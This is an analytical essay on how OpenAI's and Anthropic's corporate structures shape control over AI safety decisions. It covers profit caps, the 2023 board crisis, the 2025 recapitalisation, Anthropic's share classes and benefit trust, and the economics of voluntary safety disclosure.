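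The cap on investors' returns could make them either more or less patient about safety. Suppose an investor's cap is 20, and a careful release of a new model would make his stake worth exactly 20, while a reckless release has equal chances of making it worth 60 or nothing. The reckless release is worth 30 on average without the cap but only 10 with it, so the cap leads him to prefer the careful one. But suppose instead that he canAccept a certain 20 by releasing now, or wait for a long safety programme with equal chances of leading to 50 or 10. Waiting is worth 30 on average without the cap but only 15 with it, so the cap leads him to prefer releasing now. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues more generally that investors with capped returns have less reason to give up value today for larger gains later, including gains from stricter safety standards.

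In these examples, the surplus above the cap goes to the nonprofit, which would get 40 half the time from the reckless release and nothing from the careful one. The cap therefore moved the financial reason to gamble from the investors to the charity that was meant to restrain them. The charity's directors couldn't keep the money themselves, but they could have found plenty of good uses for it.

Weiss adds that caps do little to restrain investors such as Microsoft, which can also profit by selling computing power to OpenAI and using its technology. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 200 times after four years and 600 after ten.

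OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission. Fried and Reiter note that the 2019 version no longer mentioned freedom from the need for financial return. The nonprofit's tax filing for 2023 still included the old phrase, along with a promise that AI would "safely" benefit humanity, but the filing for 2024 had neither. Fried told Fortune that losing "safely" was "not that consequential", because OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general still requires a focus on safety (Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). He is probably right about the legal effect. But keeping a reassuring word on a tax form is easy, so outsiders may reasonably wonder why OpenAI removed it.

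### Five days in November 2023

By late 2023 Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no vote on the nonprofit's board. The board's six members were Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The directors could remove one another and dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors.

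At noon on Friday 17 November, directors told Altman on a video call that they had removed him as chief executive and director. Brockman resigned in protest. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

The directors' motives for dismissing Altman are still disputed. Fried and Reiter think they acted at least partly because they worried that Altman was commercialising products too fast and telling the board too little. The board had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Personal relations may have mattered too. The dismissal therefore doesn't clearly show whether the board would stop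 a dangerous model.

Over the weekend Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's own managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team, and it assured OpenAI's employees of jobs there.

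On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it, although he had helped remove Altman. Within five days of the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again. Of the four directors behind the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman later rejoined the board.

The employees had money at stake because they had been expecting to sell shares to outside investors. After the dismissal, some of those investors pulled out and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. A sale to Thrive that went ahead in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have sold for about $2.8 million, if nothing else had changed. But employees who trusted Altman, or feared that their work would fall apart without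 him, would also have signed. The letter is therefore poor evidence of the staff's motives, though it is still good evidence of their power.

### Formal and real authority

A reader of OpenAI's documents in October 2023 would have correctly concluded that the board could dismiss Altman. To predict what happened next, the reader would also have had to distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, as Aghion and Tirole did in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a person with formal authority often follows the advice of someone better informed, who then has the real authority.

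Suppose a board has a 20% chance of understanding a decision well enough to make it alone, and its managers have a 90% chance. The board then makes 20% of decisions itself. When only the managers understand a decision, the board follows their recommendation, which happens 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8% of cases, nobody knows enough to act. If the board raises its own chance to 50%, it follows the managers only 45% of the time. But managers who expect to be overruled may put less effort into finding good projects. If their chance of understanding a decision drops to 60%, the board follows them 30% of the time, and nobody knows enough to act in 20% of cases. Aghion and Tirole thought owners sometimes leave managers real authority to preserve their effort.

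The ChatGPT release fits this model well, since a board can't question a decision it hasn't heard about. The dismissal fits less well, because the directors had decided and acted. They failed because others could withhold what OpenAI needed.

Weiss shows how even perfectly public-spirited directors can give in to such a threat. Suppose a product would do society 5 units of good as it is, or 15 with an extra safety feature, and an investor threatens to close the company unless it releases the product at once. Closing would do no good, so the directors release the product without the feature, and society misses out on 10 units of good. If the product would instead do 5 units of harm without the feature and 5 of good with it, the directors let the company close, and society misses out on 5. The threat changes the outcome unless the product would do harm either way, in which case the directors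 would never have released it.

OpenAI's board was in a worse position than the directors in this example, because closing the company wouldn't have stopped the work. Most of the staff would have continued it at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. If the directors thought that Altman's return would do 10 units of harm and the staff's move to Microsoft would do 20, they should have given in, however much they cared about safety.

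The board might have been able to enforce a narrower decision. Employees have good reason to leave if the board's decision is likely to hurt them more than changing employers would, but delaying one product might not hurt them that much. The board used its most drastic power with little warning and only a brief explanation, so its defeat doesn't show that it would also have lost a dispute over one model.

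### When staff and suppliers own shares

Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies gradually lose their social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a buyer offers shareholders an extra $10 a share and plans to raise the company's profits by polluting. One shareholder would pay $1,000 to prevent the pollution, but the chance that his shares decide the outcome is 1 in 10,000. He therefore counts the harm as only 10 cents and accepts the offer. Managers who expect this may have the company pollute before any takeover, to keep the share price up and deter buyers.

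*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the idea to private AI companies, where the main danger comes from employees and suppliers rather than scattered shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic took power away from investors but gave large shareholdings to these groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Ordinary investors can sell their shares or complain, but researchers who are hard to replace can stop the work by leaving, and Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI's work by withdrawing its computing power. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

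The chapter presents this account of November 2023 as partly speculation, but it helps to explain why the board lost to people who held shares, even though it had no shareholders to answer to. The chapter suggests that companies pay these people in cash raised through unusual kinds of debt. For example, a company could issue cheap debt that turns into shares if it abandons its mission, which would make the existing shares less valuable. The chapter acknowledges that few investors would lend on those terms.

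### The October 2025 recapitalisation

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and give it shares instead. Investors had leverage because a $6.6 billion funding round that year depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. In April 2025 a group of AI researchers and legal and financial experts, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* reports that some former employees also filed a brief urging a federal court to take OpenAI's original nonprofit form seriously.

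In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that the company still planned to drop the capped-profit structure. Altman told employees that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, when the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

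All of OpenAI's owners now hold the same ordinary kind of stock, which most observers took to mean that the profit caps were gone. Weiss is more careful, and cites critics who say that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what happened to the caps. If the caps are gone, what the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. For example, if the caps had let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received everything above that. The $1 trillion figure is hypothetical, because OpenAI never published the real total.

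| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit receives under the caps | Nonprofit receives with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if OpenAI becomes worth many times that. It also received a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would restore some of the loss. The new terms also changed the nonprofit's incentives. Under the caps, a fall in OpenAI's value from $900 billion to $800 billion would have cost the nonprofit nothing, but a 26% stake would lose $26 billion. The nonprofit therefore has more reason to worry about how a safety delay would affect the share price.

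The attorneys general obtained several undertakings in return for not objecting. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, listed the main ones when she finished her review:

- The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards, and can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
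- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, whose meetings he can attend as an observer.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not sit on OpenAI Group's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

Formally, OpenAI's safety committee is a stronger constraint than a safety policy that management can rewrite. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen have proposed that corporate law require every AI startup to have a board-level safety committee, and OpenAI's goes further because it belongs to the nonprofit. It also has the kind of narrow power that the 2023 board might have used more successfully. But Aghion and Tirole's point applies here too, because the committee needs OpenAI's staff to tell it what their tests found and what the results mean, and it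 may have only a few days before a launch to disagree.

In June 2026 Gioino reported that nearly every Foundation director also sat on OpenAI Group's board. A director who has approved a launch for the company is unlikely to vote against it for the charity. Fried told her that Altman had selected the current board, and said he didn't expect it to do "anything crazy" soon. He added that such arrangements have to work for decades, under successors who may be less friendly to management.

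### Who can enforce the undertakings, and who can change them?

The two attorneys general, who supervise charities in their states, can enforce the undertakings. They can also agree to change the undertakings without the consent of the researchers and Nobel laureates who wrote to them, or of anyone else a dangerous model might harm. Weiss cites research that finds such supervision is often weak because attorneys general have few staff for it and seldom act. The Foundation's directors could also go to court, but most of them would be suing a company they help run.

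Attorneys general do sometimes act forcefully. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, decided to sell the company, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it might harm the local community. He won a preliminary injunction, and the trust abandoned the sale. Klick and Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that his intervention cost the trust, which supports a school for poor children, about $850 million. The case suggests that an attorney general can stop a charity from giving up control, but may do so to protect local jobs and win votes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also obtained a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state, which voters can check more easily than the quality of a safety review.

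Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original promises. Gioino reports that he dropped one lawsuit in June 2024 and filed a similar one in August, and that a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. The verdict doesn't establish that OpenAI's structure works, because a defendant can win if the claimant waited too long or had no right to enforce the promise. But few other private claimants are likely to try if a co-founder with enormous resources couldn't win.

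In June 2026 Gioino reported that OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public, which would test the undertakings again. Under the present terms, buyers won't elect any directors, so some may pay less for the shares. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI struggles to get a reasonable valuation, it may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. G, the gain from reversing a governance feature, could then be tens of billions of dollars, and two elected officials would decide whether OpenAI gets it. A public request would at least give outsiders time to object, as they did in 2025.

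### The precedent of Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have raised money from investors and let self-appointed guardians override those investors for the sake of a mission at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They argue that such guardians can do too much as well as too little, because nobody can replace them and nothing rewards them for serving the mission well. "Ben & Jerry's risk" is their term for the danger that guardians both harm investors and defeat their own purpose.

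When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the subsidiary an independent board. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors. The board was responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The arrangement worked without a public fight for about 20 years. The board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008.

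In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided, against Unilever's wishes, to stop sales in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law didn't let the licensee sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories. The chief executive added a promise to the announcement, over the board's objections, that the company would stay in Israel through another arrangement. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, both in Israel and in the territories where the board had tried to end sales.

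Unilever later moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. As it was spun off, Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which removed the chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. The former directors are challenging the changes in court, but Magnum was able to remove three of them from a board that Unilever had treated as untouchable for years just by amending the bylaws.

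Fried and Reiter probably overstate the damage to investors. They cite a loss of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value, but acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. OpenAI's valuation reached $80 billion three months after its investors faced ruin in November 2023. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in their paper.

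The claim that OpenAI's board defeated its own purpose is stronger. The board tried to remove Altman and lost most of its members instead, and several safety-minded researchers later left the company. But nobody knows what would have happened if the board had done nothing, and some of those researchers might have left anyway.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's and blames a parent company that nobody could restrain. But in both accounts, Unilever prevailed. It controlled the money, the chief executive and the Ben & Jerry's website, while the independent directors had little besides their legal rights. OpenAI's nonprofit has much broader powers than those directors had, since it can replace the company's entire board. But in 2023 it had no better control over the people and computers the company depended on.

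### Foundations that have kept control

Many companies in northern Europe have belonged to foundations for generations, which shows that nonprofit control can last. Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less than others, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Such companies are also reasonably profitable, according to other research. They do best, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, when the foundation's directors stay somewhat separate from the company's managers but think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI's boards overlap, so it doesn't fit the first condition well.

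A foundation's control can also be binding. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the capital of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other directors announced they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation about the board's future. The staff didn't threaten to follow them, and the foundation got the board it wanted.

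Comparing OpenAI with these companies overstates how well its nonprofit control is likely to hold. Researchers mostly study foundations that kept control for a long time, rather than those that lost it early. Fried and Reiter also point out that the missions of the Hershey trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation fit well with their companies' profits, so the two seldom conflict. Unlike Bosch, the German engineering company, and Patagonia, the clothing maker, OpenAI has outside investors looking for a return, and its mission may one day require it to hold back its most valuable product. When Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced directors, it was trying to make the company perform better, which most shareholders want anyway.

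## What does Anthropic's prospectus show about who controls the company?

Anthropic's seven co-founders all used to work at OpenAI, and one of them, Dario Amodei, wrote most of the document that commits OpenAI to developing AI safely. Anthropic, which they started in 2021, is a public benefit corporation and is not controlled by a charity. Since 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body without a financial stake, has had a growing say in who sits on Anthropic's board. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

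This was easy to believe when the trust had not yet put anyone on the board, but it is harder to believe now that the trust can elect four of the seven directors, because a majority of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, gives outsiders a much better idea of what would happen if the trust's directors and the founders disagreed.

### What outsiders knew before the listing

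Even at a public benefit corporation, shareholders can normally replace directors who give up too much profit for the public's sake. Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that someone else would choose most of the directors. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, and the number of directors they elect rises over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the aim is to give directors the "accountability and incentives" to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit. The five trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

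Anthropic's charter defines its public benefit vaguely. The 2021 version committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety promises, obtained the charters from the state of Delaware, and Willison (2026) found the change in them. A court would struggle to decide which products fail either test, so who the directors are matters more than which wording they have to apply.

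In 2024 Stein-Perlman objected that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had disclosed that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it hadn't disclosed how large a supermajority this took, so outsiders couldn't tell how hard the rules made such a change. A few big investors might gather 60% of the votes among themselves, but 90% would be much harder. The trust agreement also let some long-standing stockholders enforce the trust, but outsiders didn't know how big a stake they needed or what enforcement could involve.

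Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required approval for certain matters from either 61% of the directors or a director elected by investors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. A bare majority chosen by the trust could not have approved these matters alone, since three directors are 60% of a board of five and four are 57% of a board of seven. The list of matters was in a private agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the rule mattered. By early October 2026 the charter no longer contained it.

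### Five classes of shares

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of shares in the prospectus. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Does it share in the company's value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between all holders | Yes |
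| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A narrow set of matters | No |

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, so the founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. In September they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly 9% to 13% of the company, depending on whether you count options and other promised shares. If they gave away 80% of these, as they have pledged, they would own 2% to 3% and still have 50.1% of the votes. By contrast, a founder whose shares carry ten votes each, like Mark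 Zuckerberg, needs a little over 9% of the company to outvote everyone else.

This separation of votes from wealth could make the company either safer or less safe. Founders who actually give their shares away have less to gain from rushing a release, but also less to lose if an accident ruins the company, because almost all of its gains and losses would fall on others.

Each founder in the LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, would need two of the other five to vote with them. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often listed as a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC.

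If the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favour. The founders' 50.1% of the vote would also split 60 to 40, so the proposal would pass by that margin, as if the Class F share didn't exist. Investors can therefore decide a vote only when the founders can't agree. The Straits Times reports that the seven founders had stayed together for the five years since they started the company.

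The arrangement ends if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the LLC for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Five founders would have to leave to start this process, which would take about 18 months. If three founders remained, two of them could direct a majority of the votes.

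Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, which have no votes and are worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. If the shares had votes, the company's leaders, who control the fund, could use them to win shareholder votes. Class N shares become voting Class A shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so they would gain votes only after the fund no longer owned them.

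### The people on the board and the trust

loops reports that in early October 2026 Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two board seats elected by ordinary shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi held a seat elected by investors. The directors in the trust's seats were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and probably Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Since the listing, the Class F share has given the founders the decisive vote on every seat that the trust doesn't fill.

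The trust also may not fully control one of the four seats that make up its majority. Mowshowitz calls this seat "trickier" than the others, and the founders reportedly have some influence over who fills it. If they can keep out candidates they dislike, the trust can count on only three of the seven directors.

The trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who heads a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The membership supports his view, since none of the four made his career in AI safety, while the founding trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. However, Bernanke's experience as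 a central banker may make him better than most engineers at telling a powerful organisation to wait.

Shah is the only founding trustee left. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in early 2026 but was no longer a trustee by October. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company that helps choose its overseers may still get agreeable ones.

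Anthropic also has more freedom than most listed companies in how it chooses directors. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors and has independent directors select or recommend board candidates. It exempts controlled companies, where one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects a majority of directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The exemption allows Daniela Amodei to sit on the nominating committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports. Her role probably makes little difference to the seats that the founders already control, but it would matter more if the committee also had a say in the trust's candidates.

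KSL also reports that Anthropic will later have a staggered, or classified, board. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders could then remove directors mid-term only for serious cause. That protection would be most useful after the Class F share ends, when the founders could no longer outvote a hostile buyer.

### When the trust wants to stop a release

Suppose the trustees think a new model is too dangerous, but the founders want to release it. The trust can't order a delay or dismiss Dario Amodei itself. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can elect and remove its own directors. It would therefore have to find directors willing to act. If the other three directors side with the founders, the result depends on the trust's fourth seat.

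| The trust's fourth seat | Votes to stop | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A director who agrees with the trust | 4 | 3 | The board stops the release |
| Empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie, and the release goes ahead |
| A director who agrees with the founders | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |

The tie-break comes from the charter that was in force in early October, and it applied only if the chief executive was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the listed company kept it, a vacancy would help the founders. The trust could dismiss a fourth director who sided with the founders, but that would produce a tie, which the founders would also win, so the trust would need a replacement it could rely on.

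The trust's power also depends on how Anthropic approves releases. If the board has to approve each one, the trust's four directors can refuse. If management can release models on its own, the four have to pass an order to stop a release, and they need to hear about the plan in time. The trust gets advance notice of some actions, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. A routine product launch is rather different from both. Gioino adds that some decisions need a supermajority of the board. If the threshold were two-thirds, the trust's directors would need a fifth vote to pass a decision, though they could still block one.

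Israel's assurance about OpenAI's crisis therefore looks too strong for the present board. Four directors could probably dismiss Amodei, just as four dismissed Altman. Amodei's allies would then have different options from Altman's, because Anthropic's founders and staff have formal votes.

### When investors want a release that the founders oppose

Suppose instead that the founders want to hold back a profitable model and investors want it on sale. Investors can't remove the founders' directors. According to the prospectus, Class A holders generally can't change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". They also bought their shares after Anthropic disclosed that it might, for the public benefit, delay or abandon opportunities. They can sell the shares, but a lower share price wouldn't quickly force the founders to give in, given how long Anthropic could last without sales.

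Investors would have a better chance with the trust's directors, who could outvote the founders' three directors. The trust's directors have to weigh both stockholders' financial interests and the public benefit, and most of them have run or helped run large companies. They might decide that the founders were being too cautious, for instance because a less careful rival would take Anthropic's customers. The founders' votes protect them far better from investors than from the trust.

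So the structure doesn't always favour caution. It gives founders considerable power when they disagree with investors, and it gives the trust a chance to correct the founders if they move too fast or too slowly. Outsiders may be wrong to assume that the trustees will always want the slower option, particularly since none of the trustees' public records includes a dispute over a model release.

### When founders and staff want to change the trust

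Published accounts seem to disagree on whether founders who lost a board vote could weaken the trust. In June 2026 Gioino reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove its directors. In early October loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Later that month Mowshowitz read the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

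All three can be right, because they were describing different documents. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must lie in the trust agreement, a private contract, and expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing. The charter that loops read did not include the founders' special votes, which are central to the charter described in the prospectus. The best reading is that a supermajority of stockholders could dismantle the trust under the trust agreement before the listing, and that the founders and staff have had that power since then through the Class F and Class E shares. It isn't clear what majority they need, whether Class A holders must also agree, or whether the stockholders' earlier power survives.

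The exact wording of the override matters because an ordinary charter amendment would probably fail without the trust's consent. Under Delaware law the board has to propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust's four directors could refuse. The trust, as the only holder of Class T, would also get a separate vote if the amendment would damage that class's special rights. An override that works without the trust's consent has to avoid both the board proposal and the class vote. For example, the charter could provide that the Class T share automatically loses its powers once enough founders and employees vote for this.

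The trust agreement would probably settle the question. US rules require companies to attach their charters, bylaws and important contracts to a prospectus as exhibits, and a list near the end of the filing shows which ones Anthropic included. It is unclear from press accounts of the filing whether the trust agreement is among them, or what is in the Voting Agreement, a private contract to which the trust seems to be a party. loops suggested that the Voting Agreement might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways, and called on Anthropic to publish both documents. Until outsiders can read the terms, it is safer to assume that the founders and staff can override the trust.

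According to Mowshowitz, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged 9,000 shares would have about nine times as many votes on the trust's future as one who has pledged 1,000, even if both had worked at Anthropic equally long. This favours people who gave or promised the most, and early employees with large holdings. They may care more than most about Anthropic's mission, but they may also want the share price to keep rising if their favourite charities are waiting for the money.

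Class E also brings employees' formal authority closer to their real authority. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023, but they defeated their board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could get part of the same result by voting, which would be less destructive than a mass departure and easier for the founders to organise.

### How much protection the trust adds

A trust that others can override still has some power. Suppose the founders and staff would lose 4 units from an override, through resignations, bad publicity and time, and 1 unit for each month a new model is delayed. The trust could then impose a delay of up to four months, but not a year, because they would accept a delay only if they lost no more from it than from an override. Anything that increases the losses from an override, such as a higher voting threshold or public attention, lets the trust impose a longer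 delay.

Jesse Fried told Gioino that the investors' power to end the trust makes the structure workable, because trustees who want to keep their positions will push the company in a certain direction without going too far. He considers Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's founders chose it freely, whereas OpenAI adapted a charity because it needed money. But he also thinks the design adds friction, since management needs more people's agreement in a fast-moving business, and he wants to see it work for 10 or 15 years before anyone copies it. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to start their own companies, did not adopt anything similar.

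His argument changes if the founders and staff now hold that power. Trustees who fear investors have a reason not to be reckless with shareholders' money, but if they fear the founders instead, they have a reason not to oppose the people they are supposed to check. The trust would then be useful mainly when the founders disagreed among themselves or enough employees sided with the trustees.

Anthropic bases its case on the founders as much as on the trust. In the prospectus, it described the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and The Straits Times reports that the company presented Founder LLC as a way to put the common good ahead of market forces. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The founders are meant to guard against investors while the trust guards against the founders,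 and these aims are compatible as long as the founders remain careful. If the founders and staff can remove the trust, however, it offers the least protection when the founders stop being careful, which is when it matters most.

The trust may also take control too late. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over once they have gone. The Class T share has no expiry date, while the founders' and employees' special shares will disappear. But he thinks the trust will take over well after AI has reached the abilities that worry people most. If the trust became strong only in the 2040s, for example, that would not help with a release decision in 2028.

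The founders' decision to keep the trust is still some evidence about them. In the earlier example, being believed careful was worth 6 to a careless developer, and a restriction it couldn't escape cost it 10. Suppose careless founders can pay 1 to try to override the trust, and lose the 10 only if the attempt fails. Adopting the trust pays for them if

1 + 10 × (chance of failure) < 6,

which means they need better than a 50% chance of success. Careless founders who expected their staff to follow them would therefore adopt the trust, and those who didn't would avoid it. About 91% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter supporting Altman, so expecting loyalty wouldn't be foolish. On the other hand, Anthropic has recruited many people who care a great deal about safety, and a founder who planned to ignore it would be taking a chance by giving them votes.

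In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discusses with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make safety precautions last when they conflict sharply with profit. In 2020 Tallarita and Lucian Bebchuk argued that company leaders have little incentive to protect other groups at shareholders' expense, because their pay and their jobs depend on shareholders. Anthropic has done more than most companies to protect its founders' jobs. This gives founders more freedom to take precautions but wouldn't motivate careless founders to take them. The trust could motivate them by threatening to replace the chief executive, provided the founders couldn't get rid of the trust first.

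## Do published safety policies predict what developers do?

If Anthropic's founders can get their way against both investors and the trust, outsiders need to know how they intend to use that power. The most detailed evidence available is the company's published safety framework. OpenAI has one too, and both companies wrote their first versions in 2023, before any law required them to. Economic theory explains when such voluntary disclosure is informative, but it applies much better to disclosures of fact than to promises about future conduct.

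### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed that companies may reveal even unflattering facts when nobody forces them to. Suppose five developers score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on the same safety test. Each can publish its score or keep quiet, but can't publish a false one. If they all keep quiet, observers assume that each scored the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes, and everyone can work out that the one still quiet did worst.

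This chain breaks if observers don't know whether a silent developer has a score to publish, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose another five developers, just as safe on average, never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. If the developers with scores of 20 and 40 also stay silent, the seven silent developers average about 51. Those two then look safer than they are, so they don't publish. Developers may also stay silent if publishing would do them enough harm, for example by revealing trade secrets. If that harm were equivalent to losing 15 points, a developer with a score of 40 would end up with 25 by publishing, which is less than the 30 that observers assign to silence.

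A developer can use its records to prove a test score, but not to prove what its leaders will do next year. Careless leaders can publish the same promise as careful ones, so observers can't tell which kind a developer has from whether it makes the promise. Developers can, however, disclose documents that already exist, such as the agreements behind Anthropic's trust. Outsiders therefore have reason to assume the worst about any terms Anthropic keeps private, unless it has some other good reason for secrecy.

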